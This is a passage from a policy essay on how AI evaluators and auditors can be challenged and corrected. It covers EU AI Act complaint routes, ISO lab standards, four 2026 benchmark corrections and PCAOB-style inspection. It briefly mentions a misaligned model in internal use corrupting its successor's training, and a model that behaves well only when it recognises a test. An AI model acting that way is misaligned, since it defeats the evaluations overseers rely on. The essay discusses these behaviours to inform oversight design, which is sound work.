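These rights apply to decisions rather than test results. EU courts generally review only acts with binding legal effects, so a provider that disputed an Article 92 evaluation would probably have to wait until the Commission acted on it before it could go to court. Judges also tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments unless it has made an obvious error. A court would therefore be good at finding out whether the Commission ignored the provider's evidence, but less useful for deciding whether a test of bioweapons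 knowledge was sound.

### What accredited laboratories have to do

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, offers one model for private evaluators. It requires a laboratory to have a documented complaints process and to describe it to any interested party that asks. Someone who wasn't involved in the disputed work must make or approve the decision on a complaint. If the laboratory reissues a report, it must mark what it has changed.

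ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, covers appeals as well as complaints. It bars anyone who has worked for or advised a client in the previous two years from resolving that client's complaint or appeal. Under this rule, an AI evaluator could not assign an appeal by OpenAI to an employee who had left OpenAI a year earlier.

Under both standards, the person who decides a challenge can work for the same organisation as the person who made the mistake. In a team of six, the decision-maker might have little independence. Accreditation bodies provide a second level of review, because they take complaints about the organisations they accredit. But an evaluator that never seeks accreditation has no duties under either standard.

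### Who has no channel?

If an evaluator wrongly clears one developer's model, a rival developer may lose customers, but the rival wasn't a party to the audit contract and has no right to see the evidence or ask for a re-test. Its best legal option may be to sue the first developer for misleading advertising. In that case, the court would judge the advertisement and consider the audit only indirectly.

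The AI Act goes a little further by allowing complaints about breaches of the Act. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office about its developer, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority. Neither article provides an appeal against an outside evaluator's clean report. A member of the public who wanted to challenge the Commission's decision in court would usually have to show that it affected them directly and individually.

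In practice, outsiders complain in public and hope the evaluator answers. This worked when a LessWrong user objected to the secrecy around OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and Epoch replied. It works best for people who have an audience and for mistakes that are visible from outside. Someone harmed by a wrongly cleared model probably has no audience and can't see the evaluator's mistake.

This makes factual checks and re-tests even more lopsided. Developers challenge findings that are too harsh, but hardly anyone is in a position to challenge findings that are too lenient. A regime could compensate by re-checking a random share of passes, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings, or by letting a consumer body or a rival pay a deposit to request a re-test, with the deposit refunded if the finding changed.

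### Four corrections in 2026

The best evidence on how evaluators handle errors comes from benchmarks, because other people can compare their published scores over time. In four cases from 2026, the organisation that produced the test or its scores itself announced the problem.

| Case | Who reported the problem | How long it stood | What happened to old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons, March | METR | At least a month | METR lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent |
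| SWE-bench Verified, February | OpenAI, which had helped create the set | About 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised others to stop |
| FrontierMath, June | Epoch AI | About 11 months for the hardest tier, up to 19 for older problems | Epoch issued a new version, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable |
| ARC-AGI-3, April | ARC Prize | A few weeks | ARC Prize revised the launch scores |

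METR's error was in the statistical model that turns task results into a time horizon. Correcting it lowered the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. At the 89-day doubling time METR reported in January, a 20 per cent cut equals about a month of progress. Such a cut is small next to METR's margins of error, which for the longest horizons span several multiples of the estimate. But an error in the statistical model shifts many scores in the same direction, and readers could not have detected it from the published margins.

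SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after human reviewers had screened out faulty ones. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had re-examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set, so if a model could not legitimately pass any of them, its highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores.

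OpenAI's audit examined problems that models had failed, which can reveal tests that are too strict. It left out the problems that models passed, where tests lenient enough to accept bad code would mostly be found. Because the two kinds of error could partly cancel out, and training exposure affected models differently, adding a fixed number of points to old scores would not correct them. Abandoning the test was probably right, but it left 18 months of rankings uncorrected. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement.

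Epoch's own correction was larger. The June update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42 per cent of all its problems and left Tier 4, the hardest group, with 43 problems, down from an original 50. An evaluator can re-mark stored answers if only the official answer was wrong, but it has to run the old models again if the question itself has changed. Otherwise people will compare scores from two different tests. In September the technology site QbitAI reported GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 alongside the best score at launch, about 5 per cent on the original 50 problems. No plausible correction would close that gap, but a correction could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

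The leading model on ARC-AGI-3 changed between two versions of ARC Prize's paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent in the March version, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent in the April revision. Both scores are so close to zero that the change doesn't usefully indicate which model was more capable, but a company that had advertised first place would have had to withdraw the claim.

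All four organisations deserve credit for correcting themselves in public, but they had incentives to do so that an auditor under contract may lack. A benchmark's reputation depends on strangers trusting it, and researchers around the world were already looking at the scores. A confidential audit of one model has far fewer readers who could find a mistake, and the auditor may prefer not to tell a client that last year's report was wrong.

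### What a correction can't undo

Taking a model off a company's servers stops new harm, but it doesn't recover malicious code the model has already written or money someone has lost. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A false alarm can also do lasting damage, because a developer that delays a launch for two months over a faulty test may permanently lose customers to a rival.

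Some of the damage may happen before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model in internal use might try to corrupt the training of its successor. If an evaluator had wrongly cleared the first model, correcting the report months later would not repair the second.

A re-test needs the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Storing a model's weights costs little. With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, they take up two terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running such a model securely for outsiders costs much more. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes later re-testing possible, though it didn't promise evaluators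 access. An audit contract could require the developer to keep the exact checkpoint, filters and test software available until the deadline for challenges.

A finding can also go out of date before a dispute over it is settled. Brundage and colleagues observe that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state its conditions explicitly and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. A power-grid report could state that it applies to one version of the safeguards and expires when the developer replaces the filter. This stops people from relying on an outdated result, but it also lets a developer escape a bad one by making a trivial update and declaring the report obsolete. The evaluator should decide whether a change is big enough to matter, and a bad finding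 should stand until someone has tested the new version.

What people do before a finding is corrected matters more the longer the correction takes. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A developer could agree to hold a release until the ten-day comment period has ended and any appeal on a serious finding has been decided. Appeals would then be expensive for the developer because they could delay the release, which is a good reason to decide them quickly.

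### Who inspects the auditors?

An appeal deals with one disputed finding, while inspecting auditors' work can uncover problems that nobody has complained about. The State of AI notes that other industries already oversee their auditors and certifiers: accounting firms undergo peer review, and organizations that issue information security certificates need accreditation from a national body.

Peer review alone has a poor record. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls and gave them a clean report, which Andersen published about a month after its client Enron filed for bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work, so its income doesn't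 depend on the auditors it inspects.

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff to check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. In 2023 they found that the auditors had too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed, and in 2024 the figure was 39 per cent. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't describe audits in general. An auditor can also reach the right answer with too little evidence, so the companies' accounts weren't necessarily wrong in all those cases, and an inspection can't replace an appeal.

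A firm inspected by the PCAOB has a right of reply much like the one an AI developer needs. It sees a draft report, and the PCAOB must attach the firm's response to the final version, leaving out confidential material. A firm that still disagrees can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the assessment. Less helpfully for the public, the PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

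Some evidence suggests that inspecting auditors improves their audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them from countries that refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weak financial controls. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial like the one in Gujarat because the countries differed in other ways, but the two findings are consistent.

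Auditors can game inspections too. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Staff then altered working papers for past audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An auditor that knows which audits will be inspected can follow the rules on those alone, just as a model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test.

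Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Unlike accountants, its inspectors could rescore a sample of a model's stored answers without knowing the original scores, rerun a test on the preserved checkpoint, and compare the first draft with the published report to see what the developer's comments had changed. Developers would have to agree in advance to let the inspectors see confidential material.

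Finding the inspectors would be harder. Most people who understand these tests work for the evaluators or the developers, and a field with a dozen or so evaluators can't easily provide a separate group of people to inspect them. Some of the work needs less specialised knowledge, though. A statistician can check a confidence interval, and an accountant can trace who paid for an audit.

Revoking an auditor's accreditation also has little effect while developers can hire auditors who lack it. The PCAOB's sanctions work because American law lets only registered firms audit public companies, so a firm that loses its registration loses that business. Illinois could give an inspector's bad report similar force by letting only inspected auditors perform its annual audits.
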